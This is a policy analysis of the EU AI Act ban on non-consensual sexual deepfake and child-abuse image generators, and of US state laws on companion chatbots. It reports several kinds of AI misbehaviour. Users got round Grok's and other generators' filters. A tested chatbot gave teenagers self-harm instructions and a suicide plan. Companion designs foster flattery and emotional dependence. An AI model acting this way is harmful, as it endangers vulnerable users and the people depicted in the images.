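Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. The person who makes a fake nude of a classmate is usually a private user, so lawmakers put most of the duty on whoever supplies the tool. The ban is a good test of this approach. As written, it works well against companies that run image services, but much less well against people who publish or alter open models.

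### How the Grok scandal led to the ban

Nudification apps had been spreading for years before Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made them an urgent political issue. In early January 2026 Grok was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*. The European Commission opened a formal investigation. X then limited image generation to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, but users still found prompts that got round these limits.

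At the time, EU law mostly dealt with sexual deepfakes after someone had made them. The AI Act provided for marking and labelling them, and the Digital Services Act required platforms to remove illegal images they knew about. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had started pushing for a ban on the tools themselves. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) attributes the biggest wave of public attention to Grok. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, said that lawmakers could not enforce human behaviour and so were "going against the technology itself".

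Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, the package that also postponed the high-risk rules. Negotiators agreed to the ban on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (Clubic, *Loi sur l'IA : l'Europe interdit les outils de nudification*, 2026). Companies had until December to adapt. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who steered the package through Parliament, said the EU was now stopping the abuse "at source" (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

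Grok is also the reason the ban covers more than purpose-built nudification apps. It is a general chatbot, so a ban on those apps alone would not have covered it.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented to the particular image. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, excludes cartoons, pictures of people who do not exist, and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The ban therefore covers a fake recording of someone's voice during sex but not an ordinary bikini picture of a colleague, even though X had to restrict images of that kind during the Grok scandal.

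Under Article 5(1b), the ban covers editing an existing intimate picture only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual act. Using AI to sharpen a stolen nude photo does not breach the ban, though it may well break other laws.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Consent is irrelevant here. The only exception is for work that national law allows, such as police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

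Under Article 5(1a), a supplier breaches either ban if it supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the material. It also does so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Unlike the high-risk rules, this second test does not depend on the purpose the provider states, so a provider cannot escape the ban by describing its image generator as a general art tool.

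Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Only the article is binding, and it is stricter, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

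The ban on use is narrower than the ban on supply. It applies only to a deployer who uses a system in order to make the material. It does not cover accidental images or the use of a badly protected system for something lawful.

Breaches carry the same fines as the Act's other bans, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, and an order to take its app off the EU market would probably hurt it more.

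### Five suppliers and users

Whom the ban binds depends on whether there is an AI system or only a model, whether someone has placed it on the market, and whether the person using it is a deployer. Under the Act, placing a system on the market means first supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free of charge.

| Who | Is there an AI system? | Commercial supply? | Deployer? | Does the ban apply? |
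|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company running a hosted image service | Yes | Yes, even if it is free | Only for the company's own use | Yes, if the safeguards are inadequate |
| Company running a nudification app | Yes | Yes | Only for the company's own use | Yes |
| Company publishing a general open-weight image model | Doubtful, if it publishes only the weights | Usually | No | Unclear |
| Hobbyist posting an altered version free of charge | Not if it is only an add-on file | Probably not | Not by posting it | Probably not |
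| Private user at home | Yes | No | Normally not, unless the use is a crime | Normally not |

### Hosted image services

Any good image generator can foreseeably be used to undress the person in a photo, so whether a hosted service is legal depends on its safeguards. Grok as it worked in January 2026 would very probably have violated the ban. Limiting the feature to subscribers would not have made it compliant, because a paywall reduces the number of users but does not stop them from making the images.

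OpenAI and Google block requests for pictures of a person naked or having sex, but Koever notes that users can get round the blocks. These workarounds do not automatically put the companies in breach. A provider has to fix a trick that works every time and spreads on a forum, because the outcome is reproducible, which is hardly true of a single image that one expert gets after hundreds of attempts. The law measures safeguards against the state of the art, so the best companies' filters will probably set the standard for everyone else.

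The company's customers can also breach the ban. A website does so as a deployer if it deliberately uses a hosted generator to make fake nudes of celebrities for its paying readers.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act where one company, or group of companies, makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, and where AI is built into the largest platforms and search engines. Grok on X falls under the AI Office, while national authorities are responsible for most small nudification sites.

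### Nudification apps

A nudification app is the easiest legal case, because its advertising shows what it is for. Under Recital 12, a company that claims to undress only people who have agreed is expected to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A box that the uploader ticks cannot do that, because the person in the picture never sees it.

The ban had little visible effect when it began. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for Indicator, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main safeguards were tick-boxes and pop-ups about consent. The investigators uploaded a photorealistic AI-made picture to ten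 sites. None blocked it because of its content, eight began undressing the person in it without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

The upload tests alone do not prove a breach, because the person in the picture did not exist and the ban covers only real people. Using a real person's photo without consent would have been abusive. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process uploads or to test them with photos donated by volunteers. A regulator may not need to do either if a site advertises undressing people in photos and its only evidence of consent is a tick-box, because the site's own pages already make a strong case.

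The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, said, "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge enforcement, but some countries were clearly not ready. Austria had not yet named a responsible authority, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), and Ireland's AI Office was five months old. Germany was better prepared, since its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had more than 40 new posts for work on the AI Act.

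Victims can file a complaint or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

At least two of the audited sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes with open weights. The companies running the sites are the providers of the banned systems. It is much less clear whether the publisher of an open-weight model like this has any duty of its own.

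### Publishers of open-weight image models

The ban applies to "AI systems", but a file of weights is a model, which under the Act becomes a system only once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish internet-freedom blog, doubts that the ban covers distributing bare weights in the same way as a finished system. The Act's definition of placing on the market mentions both AI systems and general-purpose models, while the ban mentions only systems, which suggests lawmakers left models out.

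There are also good arguments that the ban can cover published model weights. Article 5(1a) refers to a system's "training" and "architecture", which mainly describe the model inside it. Recital 12 says that corrective measures should suit the way a provider releases its system, "such as open-source releases", so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases. A publisher that offers its weights with a ready-made program or a demonstration website supplies a system in any case.

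The requirement of commercial activity is less of an obstacle, because a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services is still acting commercially.

If the ban does apply, the publisher's duties depend on what counts as "significant technical modification". On a home computer, a user may be able to switch off a separate safety filter by changing a line of code, or load an add-on file that someone else has made. If these steps don't count as significant, the publisher must anticipate them and build protection into the model itself, for example by keeping nude pictures out of the training data. Deleting a filter would not undo that protection. If the steps do count as significant, shipping the filter is enough, even though anyone can remove it a minute later.

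Koever reports that a person who makes targeted changes to an open model, such as removing its safeguards, counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. That is sensible for someone who retrains a model to produce nudes, but less convincing for someone who only deletes a filter, because under recital 12 providers should plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant modification.

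AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies the effects of automated systems, has warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse. It says this would severely harm independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The concern is reasonable, since those companies can keep their models on their own servers and filter every request. But that does not mean developers of open models should have no duties before release.

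### Hobbyists who alter a model

The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but Alexandersson points out that the exemption does not cover banned ones. A hobbyist who retrains an open model to undress people and posts it for free on a model host therefore cannot use the open licence as a defence. Alexandersson argues that anyone who retrains an open model or makes an add-on for undressing people becomes a provider. The purpose is clear if the description advertises it.

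A hobbyist who uploads these files may still escape the ban. Most such uploads are probably bare models or small add-on files rather than finished systems. Someone who posts a file in their spare time and earns nothing from it is also hardly engaged in commercial activity, though taking paid requests or using the free file to advertise a subscription would change that. The ban also covers "putting into service", but that means supplying a system directly to a deployer or for one's own use, and the people who download the file are mostly private users, not deployers.

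Even the purpose of many models would be hard to prove. Few of the almost 35,000 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues found were labelled as sexual, and the makers of the rest could say they were meant for portraits.

Britain uses criminal law against the makers of these tools. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences of making or supplying nudification tools. Such an offence works better against hobbyists than a product rule, because the case does not depend on how a market is defined.

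### Private users at home

A model running on a home computer is an AI system, because the user has added the software that makes the weights usable, but the user has not supplied it to anybody. The text does not clearly ban private individuals from using such a system. Article 5(1a) bans use only by a "deployer", and the personal-use exclusion means a private user normally is not one. Alexandersson nevertheless writes that the ban on use now covers private individuals, and Heinz and Batista Cabanas also list users among its targets.

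Criminal use may fall outside the AI Act's exemption for personal use, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat criminal activity as never purely personal. On that reading, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague is a deployer if his country criminalises making the picture, but not if it criminalises only sharing and he keeps the picture to himself. It is odd for an EU ban to depend on national criminal law, but this matters little in practice because the Act would apply to him only where the police can already act. EU law also bars member states from punishing a person twice for the same conduct.

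### What criminal law adds

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, Directive 2024/1385, deals with the people who spread the images. Member states have until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of someone without consent and then make it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not cover making an image and keeping it, and may not cover sending it to one person, but countries may pass stricter laws.

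*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A reasonable belief that the person consented is a defence. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try these cases. Scotland has consulted on similar offences.

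South Korea has one of the strictest laws, with up to seven years in prison for making a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing, buying, saving or watching one. Korea's AI Basic Act puts no duties on private users, so criminal law is the main constraint on them. Australia's federal offence covers transmitting the images and carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the offender also created or altered them. The state of Victoria also punishes producing them.

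These criminal laws can apply to private users whatever tool they used, which the AI Act mostly cannot, but the police have to learn about the image first. They are also poorly suited to dealing with schoolchildren, like the eleven boys in the Spanish case. Taking nudification apps offline would protect their classmates without prosecuting children.

Britain may extend its law further. On the day the EU ban began, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on further action against degrading and misogynistic behaviour online (*Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026).

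### Critics who want less and critics who want more

European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the ban is too broad. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, accepts that the harm is severe but warns that vague ideas of intimacy and sexual content could affect consenting adults, sex workers, information about sexual health and security research. It also argues that a company should not be liable merely because someone can trick or adapt its general-purpose system.

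The final text largely resolves the concern about liability, since a provider with reasonable safeguards is not automatically in breach when someone gets around them. The concern about excessive filtering is stronger, because a company that risks losing 7 percent of its turnover has little reason to allow any nudity. Recital 12 explicitly leaves room for medical images and for pictures made with consent, but a cautious company may still block a clinic's drawing of a breast examination.

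EDRi also criticises how lawmakers passed the ban. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the list of banned practices, but lawmakers put the ban into a package meant to simplify the rules, with little public consultation. This haste may be why the position of open models is unclear. The same paper points out that companies in the EU can still develop banned systems and sell them abroad.

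The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation thinks the rules are too weak. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" such deepfakes, including 46 women, or roughly one in six women MEPs. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time, and many of the other results were old search entries with no image behind them.

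The researchers also found 22 MEPs on "gateway" sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification app. These sites are a greater worry for the ban, because a gateway site may run no AI system and so can send visitors to a banned app without breaching it. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also note that platforms in the United States and Britain must remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Gateway sites look easier to cover, because each has an operator and a visible purpose. Covering open models means deciding how much a publisher must do about misuse by people it does not know.

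The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the new bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Like its earlier guidelines on banned practices, they will not be binding. For open models, the most important term to explain is "significant technical modification", which determines whether the publisher or the person who alters the model has to prevent the images.

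## Duties on chatbot providers

Twelve US states place duties on companies that run chatbots for the public, usually called operators. These laws apply even when no professional deploys the chatbot, and most apply whether or not the company calls its product a therapist. They therefore cover ordinary private conversations more directly than the EU's AI Act does, although most of their stronger duties protect only children.

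### What the twelve laws have in common

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion bot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force on that date, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each passed a second, stricter law since 1 September 2026.

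Other counts are higher because they include narrower laws. An August tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including a Maine law that requires only disclosure. JCOTS's figure of 16 states may be a count of laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), lawmakers in 37 states had introduced about 126 chatbot bills that year by November.

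All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. In most of these states, a company may not offer a chatbot without such a protocol. Several laws also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's also covers other licensed professionals, such as lawyers and dietitians.

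The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but laws in five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The definition matters because most adults who seek emotional support from a chatbot probably use a general-purpose one. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

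### California: check ages or protect everyone

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that it covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because this definition depends on what the product can do, the law probably covers some general chatbots. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

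Under SB 243, an operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must publish its crisis protocol. Both duties protect adults as well as children. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, anyone injured by a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The second law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law builds on a ballot initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped in favour of ordinary legislation. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, records that the legislature's two chambers passed it by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September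 2026, and most of its duties start in July 2027.

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The phone's operating system will send apps the user's age bracket. Websites often don't receive this information, so their operators need another method, and under the state's proposed rules a user's own statement of age is not enough. An operator that excludes children has few duties under SB 1119 beyond checking ages and publishing how it checks them.

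An operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, the chatbot may not use memories of earlier conversations, send push notifications, or let a child chat for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

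The time limits are not especially strict. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, so a child who matched that average would stay under the daily limit but might reach the single-session limit.

The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour listed in the bill text published by CalMatters (2026). They include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Rauh and colleagues found several of these designs in companion apps.

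In California, the chatbot also must not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. A company that does not declare a medical purpose therefore has to stop its chatbot from acting as a child's therapist. In the EU, a company can usually avoid the rules on medical products by not declaring a medical purpose.

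Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations, or their parents, can also sue. Operators must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The whole companion-app market was on track to earn far less than $500 million in 2025, so the first audits will mostly cover general chatbots from large companies.

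### New York: twelve barred features

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about two months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), an operator may not provide any of twelve "unsafe" features to a user unless it has checked, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor. The operator therefore may not provide these features to an adult whose age it has not checked.

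The law covers any generative AI system with a conversational interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The exemptions for customer service, research and technical help apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else, so general chatbots are not exempt.

Some of the barred features make a chatbot seem like a person. It may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or present its answers as personal opinions. Others, such as flattery and unprompted questions about the user's feelings, deepen attachment. The chatbot may not use personal or health information the user gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours earlier. The list also includes sexually explicit output, promoting self-harm and encouraging secrecy. The state attorney general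 can add other features that simulate companionship.

New York is stricter than California because its ban applies to features that produce the barred output "at any point" in a conversation. It has no defence for a company that took reasonable measures. Under a literal reading, one flattering reply to a child could break the law, although the attorney general is unlikely to sue over one. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to give up its profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

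Two of the bans could get in the way of good crisis care. New York bars unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and a cautious company might train its chatbot to ask fewer questions about emotions. In tests by Vowels and colleagues, chatbots were already weakest at finding out more about the danger. The other ban would stop a chatbot from using what a teenager said about suicide the day before. The attorney general could reduce both problems with rules that clarify what a chatbot may do in a crisis.

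### Connecticut: foreseeable harm

Connecticut bars operators from offering a companion to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful behaviour, according to DLA Piper (2026). This includes encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. It also includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions (Tobey and colleagues).

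The rule could amount to a ban on companions for minors. Cantor and colleagues found that the major chatbots, even on their own websites, sometimes answered the most dangerous questions about suicide directly. Any of them is therefore foreseeably capable of giving an answer that encourages self-harm, although a regulator might read "capable" to require more than a rare failure.

In 2025 California's legislature passed a similar rule, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain actions, according to a California Legislature analysis. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using such tools. SB 1119 instead lets companies that take reasonable precautions admit children.

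Connecticut's duties towards adults are more conventional. Operators must disclose that the companion is AI and refer users who mention suicide, self-harm or imminent violence to help. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, the disclosure must appear every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, although DLA Piper describes an hourly notice for everyone. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* reports that the attorney general enforces the general rules, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

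### Colorado: a reasonable estimate of age

Colorado passed its chatbot law in May 2026, the same month it replaced its 2024 AI Act. The chatbot law covers the private conversations that the replacement leaves out. It applies to AI services open to the general public that primarily simulate human conversation (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026).

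From January 2027, operators must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer points or rewards for using the chatbot, and must take technically feasible measures to prevent sexual content and "statements that simulate emotional dependence". Operators must give parents tools to manage their child's account. For users of all ages, operators must disclose that the service is AI, follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and report on that protocol to the attorney general every year.

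Colorado does not require operators to be certain of a user's age, and it gives them more freedom than New York does to decide how to prevent harm. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, which would be low for a large company unless each affected user counted as a separate violation.

| Law | Chatbots covered | When the protections for minors apply | Main approach |
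|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | When the operator knows the user is a minor, until SB 1119 replaces this part | Disclosure and a crisis protocol |
| California SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | After an age check, or for everyone | Safer defaults, risk assessments and audits |
| New York S9051B | Almost any general chatbot | Unless an age check shows the user is an adult | Twelve barred features |
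| Connecticut SB 5 | Those that simulate human conversation | When the user is under 18 | No companion if certain harms are foreseeable |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Public services that mainly simulate conversation | When the operator knows the user is a minor, after estimating ages | Reasonable measures and yearly reports |

### Congress and the White House

Congress was considering three federal chatbot bills in late August 2026. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the KIDS Act had passed the House, and the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had passed Senate committees. The main chatbot duty the tracker lists for the KIDS Act is a disclosure every three hours, which is similar to the weakest part of the state laws.

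Congress could write a federal law that overrides the state laws. If that law set a weak standard, many users would have less protection than they have now. But without a federal law, companies must follow definitions and deadlines that vary by state, and people in most states have no specific protection.

President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Connecticut passed legislation despite the order.

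The order makes an exception for child safety, which JCOTS reports is one reason several states concentrated on minors. The exception may also leave state protections for adults more exposed to a federal challenge than those for children.

### Britain, Australia, China and the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other. A chatbot that only talks with one user at a time and does not search the web can fall outside both groups. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those duties would cover answers that encourage it, but not poor advice or designs that create dependence.

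Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes that its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered in September 2025. Since March 2026, companies offering AI companions have had to keep sexual material and content that promotes self-harm away from children. Companies face penalties of up to A$49.5 million for the most serious breaches. Like most of the US laws, the codes focus on minors.

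In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that proposed broader protection for adults. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, watch for signs of dependence, and have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It also required a guardian's consent for children to use emotional companions. Human takeover goes beyond a link to a crisis line, but it requires trained staff at all hours and gives the company, and potentially the state, a closer view of private conversations.

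The EU plans to deal with addictive and manipulative design in the Digital Fairness Act. In April 2026 Goutbeek expected the proposal in the second half of the year. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text and give companies time to comply, so new duties are probably years away.

Goutbeek wants the Digital Fairness Act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, and to impose a duty of care for systems used in emotionally sensitive situations. Goutbeek also proposes independent ratings of companion design, modelled on Europe's crash tests for new cars, and argues that the rules should depend on how people use a product, because many users start with practical tasks and only later confide in it. Such rules would protect the depressed man even though his chatbot's provider never described it as a therapist.

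The ratings could start before the other two measures, because testers can examine a chatbot without access to private conversations. But the ratings would not show how a heavy user's relationship with a chatbot develops over a year.

### How much adults gain

In all twelve states, the depressed man would learn that he was talking to a machine and should get a referral to crisis services if he mentioned suicide. Oregon's law also requires the operator to provide additional help based on clinical practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. None of the four designs requires good advice for an adult who is miserable but not suicidal.

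JCOTS found documented harms among adults as well as minors and recommended reducing extreme harms for all users. States have also turned to consumer protection law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under it, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

There is a good case for treating adults differently. Someone may knowingly want a companion that remembers their life and speaks affectionately, and Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users found a tiny average link between early use and later well-being. JCOTS suggests protective defaults that users can change, which seems to suit adults better than a ban or no protections. New York unintentionally comes close to this. Adults who have not proved their age get the protections, but they must prove it to get the other features,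 even if they only want a chatbot with a longer memory.

### Flattery, opinions and free speech

New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. Telling a nervous student that an essay is good may be honest, kind or manipulative, depending on the essay. Gluck told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California bans only praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context. A court must still use judgement, but it can compare the praise with its context.

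Industry groups fear that vague terms will make companies withdraw useful products. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) warns of a chilling effect on beneficial AI for young people and wants the rules to protect children under 13 rather than under 18. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which comments on an earlier version of the bill, argues that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

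These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, but overreaction is a real risk because each violation can cost $25,000. A company could respond by barring everyone under 18 from a chatbot they use for schoolwork. The law does not make this necessary, since a company can also build a chatbot that explains algebra without telling students it loves them.

The US Constitution may also limit these laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, because states may keep pornography from children. Rules on sexual conversations with chatbots resemble the Texas law, while a ban on chatbots expressing opinions looks more like the video game ban.

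Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Even if other courts reach the same conclusion, users may have a right to receive the information a chatbot provides.

JCOTS recommends regulating design features rather than content, which would probably be safer legally. Limits on notifications and session length, for example, do not depend on what the chatbot says. New York calls all twelve of its categories design features, but it defines most of them by the chatbot's output, so a court may treat them as restrictions on content.

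### Whether crisis protocols work

All twelve laws rely on crisis protocols, but there is little evidence on how well these protect people. The available tests measure what a chatbot replies, not whether users call the crisis line or are safer a week later. In tests such as *DistressBench*, replies often fall short even when the model detects the crisis.

Chatbot safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. Goutbeek cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT explained within two minutes how to self-harm, and after 65 minutes it produced a detailed suicide plan and note. The test took place in 2025, before OpenAI made some of its improvements. California's one-hour limit might have cut off the longer exchange, but it would not have prevented the two-minute failure.

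Most state laws leave the quality of the protocol to the operator. Connecticut requires "evidence-based methods" to detect danger and "clinical best practices" to respond, but defines neither term. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Requiring operators to test their protocols in long conversations and publish the results, including the false-alarm rate, would be better. That would set a standard without writing one version of clinical practice into law.

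The reporting duties should produce some evidence, because SB 243 requires California's Office of Suicide Prevention to publish data from operators' reports, which include the number of crisis referrals. But a rise in referrals could mean that more people are in danger, that detection has improved or that there are more false alarms. Researchers would need to follow up with consenting users to find out whether the referrals helped.

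Even an imperfect protocol for referring users to a hotline is probably worth having. A referral is easy to make, and a user who ignores it is not obviously worse off, provided the chatbot keeps talking. The greater danger is that a company will treat the hotline message as the end of its responsibility.

### Privacy

Crisis detection requires scanning intimate messages, and California's parent alerts also disclose something about the conversation. A teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be good if they talk to an adult instead but dangerous if the problem is at home. SB 1119 partly allows for this. The operator must not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any alert.

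Once operators in California have identified an imminent threat or learned that a child has died or been seriously harmed, they must also keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. They must keep these records for at least three years. The records would help families who sue, but they are also very sensitive. New York limits what a chatbot can remember about a minor but does not require the company to delete the conversation.

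Age checks collect information about adults as well. New York requires operators to offer a method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data after the check.

### Small and foreign apps

Unlike large companies, many companion app operators have no lawyers, US offices or reputation to protect. A California Legislature analysis refers to "thousands of knockoffs" and cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide, but lists the number of operators serving the state as unknown.

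New York's law applies to companies outside the state if their users are in New York, but a judgment against an anonymous developer in another country does not guarantee payment. European regulators already have this problem with companion apps that have no EU representative. Fines per day or per child would ruin a small company that stays within the law's reach, so they may persuade some to comply, but others can close and reopen under a new name.

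The laws may also give foreign apps an advantage. If ChatGPT must flatter users less and forget what a teenager said yesterday, a foreign app that ignores the law can advertise a more flattering chatbot that remembers past conversations. New York's broad definition covers both products, so any advantage there will depend on whether the attorney general pursues small apps as well as famous ones.

### Where users go instead

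Users can get around the new restrictions by giving a false age, switching to an app that ignores the law, or using a VPN to appear to be in another state. VPN companies reported large jumps in British sign-ups when Britain began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025. The sign-ups show that some people avoid checks, but not how many of them were children or how many others stopped visiting the sites.

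People who are already attached to a chatbot have the strongest reason to switch when a law requires the removal of one of its features. According to Goutbeek, users described something like mourning a partner when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and the company restored the feature. OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it, after protests from users who had bonded with it. A company cannot reverse a legally required removal in the same way. Some users will accept the change, but the most dependent may move to a product with weaker safeguards. Operators could reduce that risk by giving notice and phasing out the feature.

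Most people who leave will probably choose another hosted app, because it takes seconds to install. Running a companion at home takes more effort, though less as small models improve. A private character that someone sets up on their own computer has no operator in the ordinary sense. The state laws apply to whoever "makes a companion chatbot available" or "provides" one, wording that fits a company running a service much better than the publisher of a general model file.

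The laws can still help even if some users move to unregulated apps. Many people who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally began by using it for work or homework and had no reason to seek out such an app. Rules on general chatbots can protect them before they become attached, which is an advantage of New York's broad definition. The rules do much less for someone who already wants a companion without limits.

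## Duties on app stores

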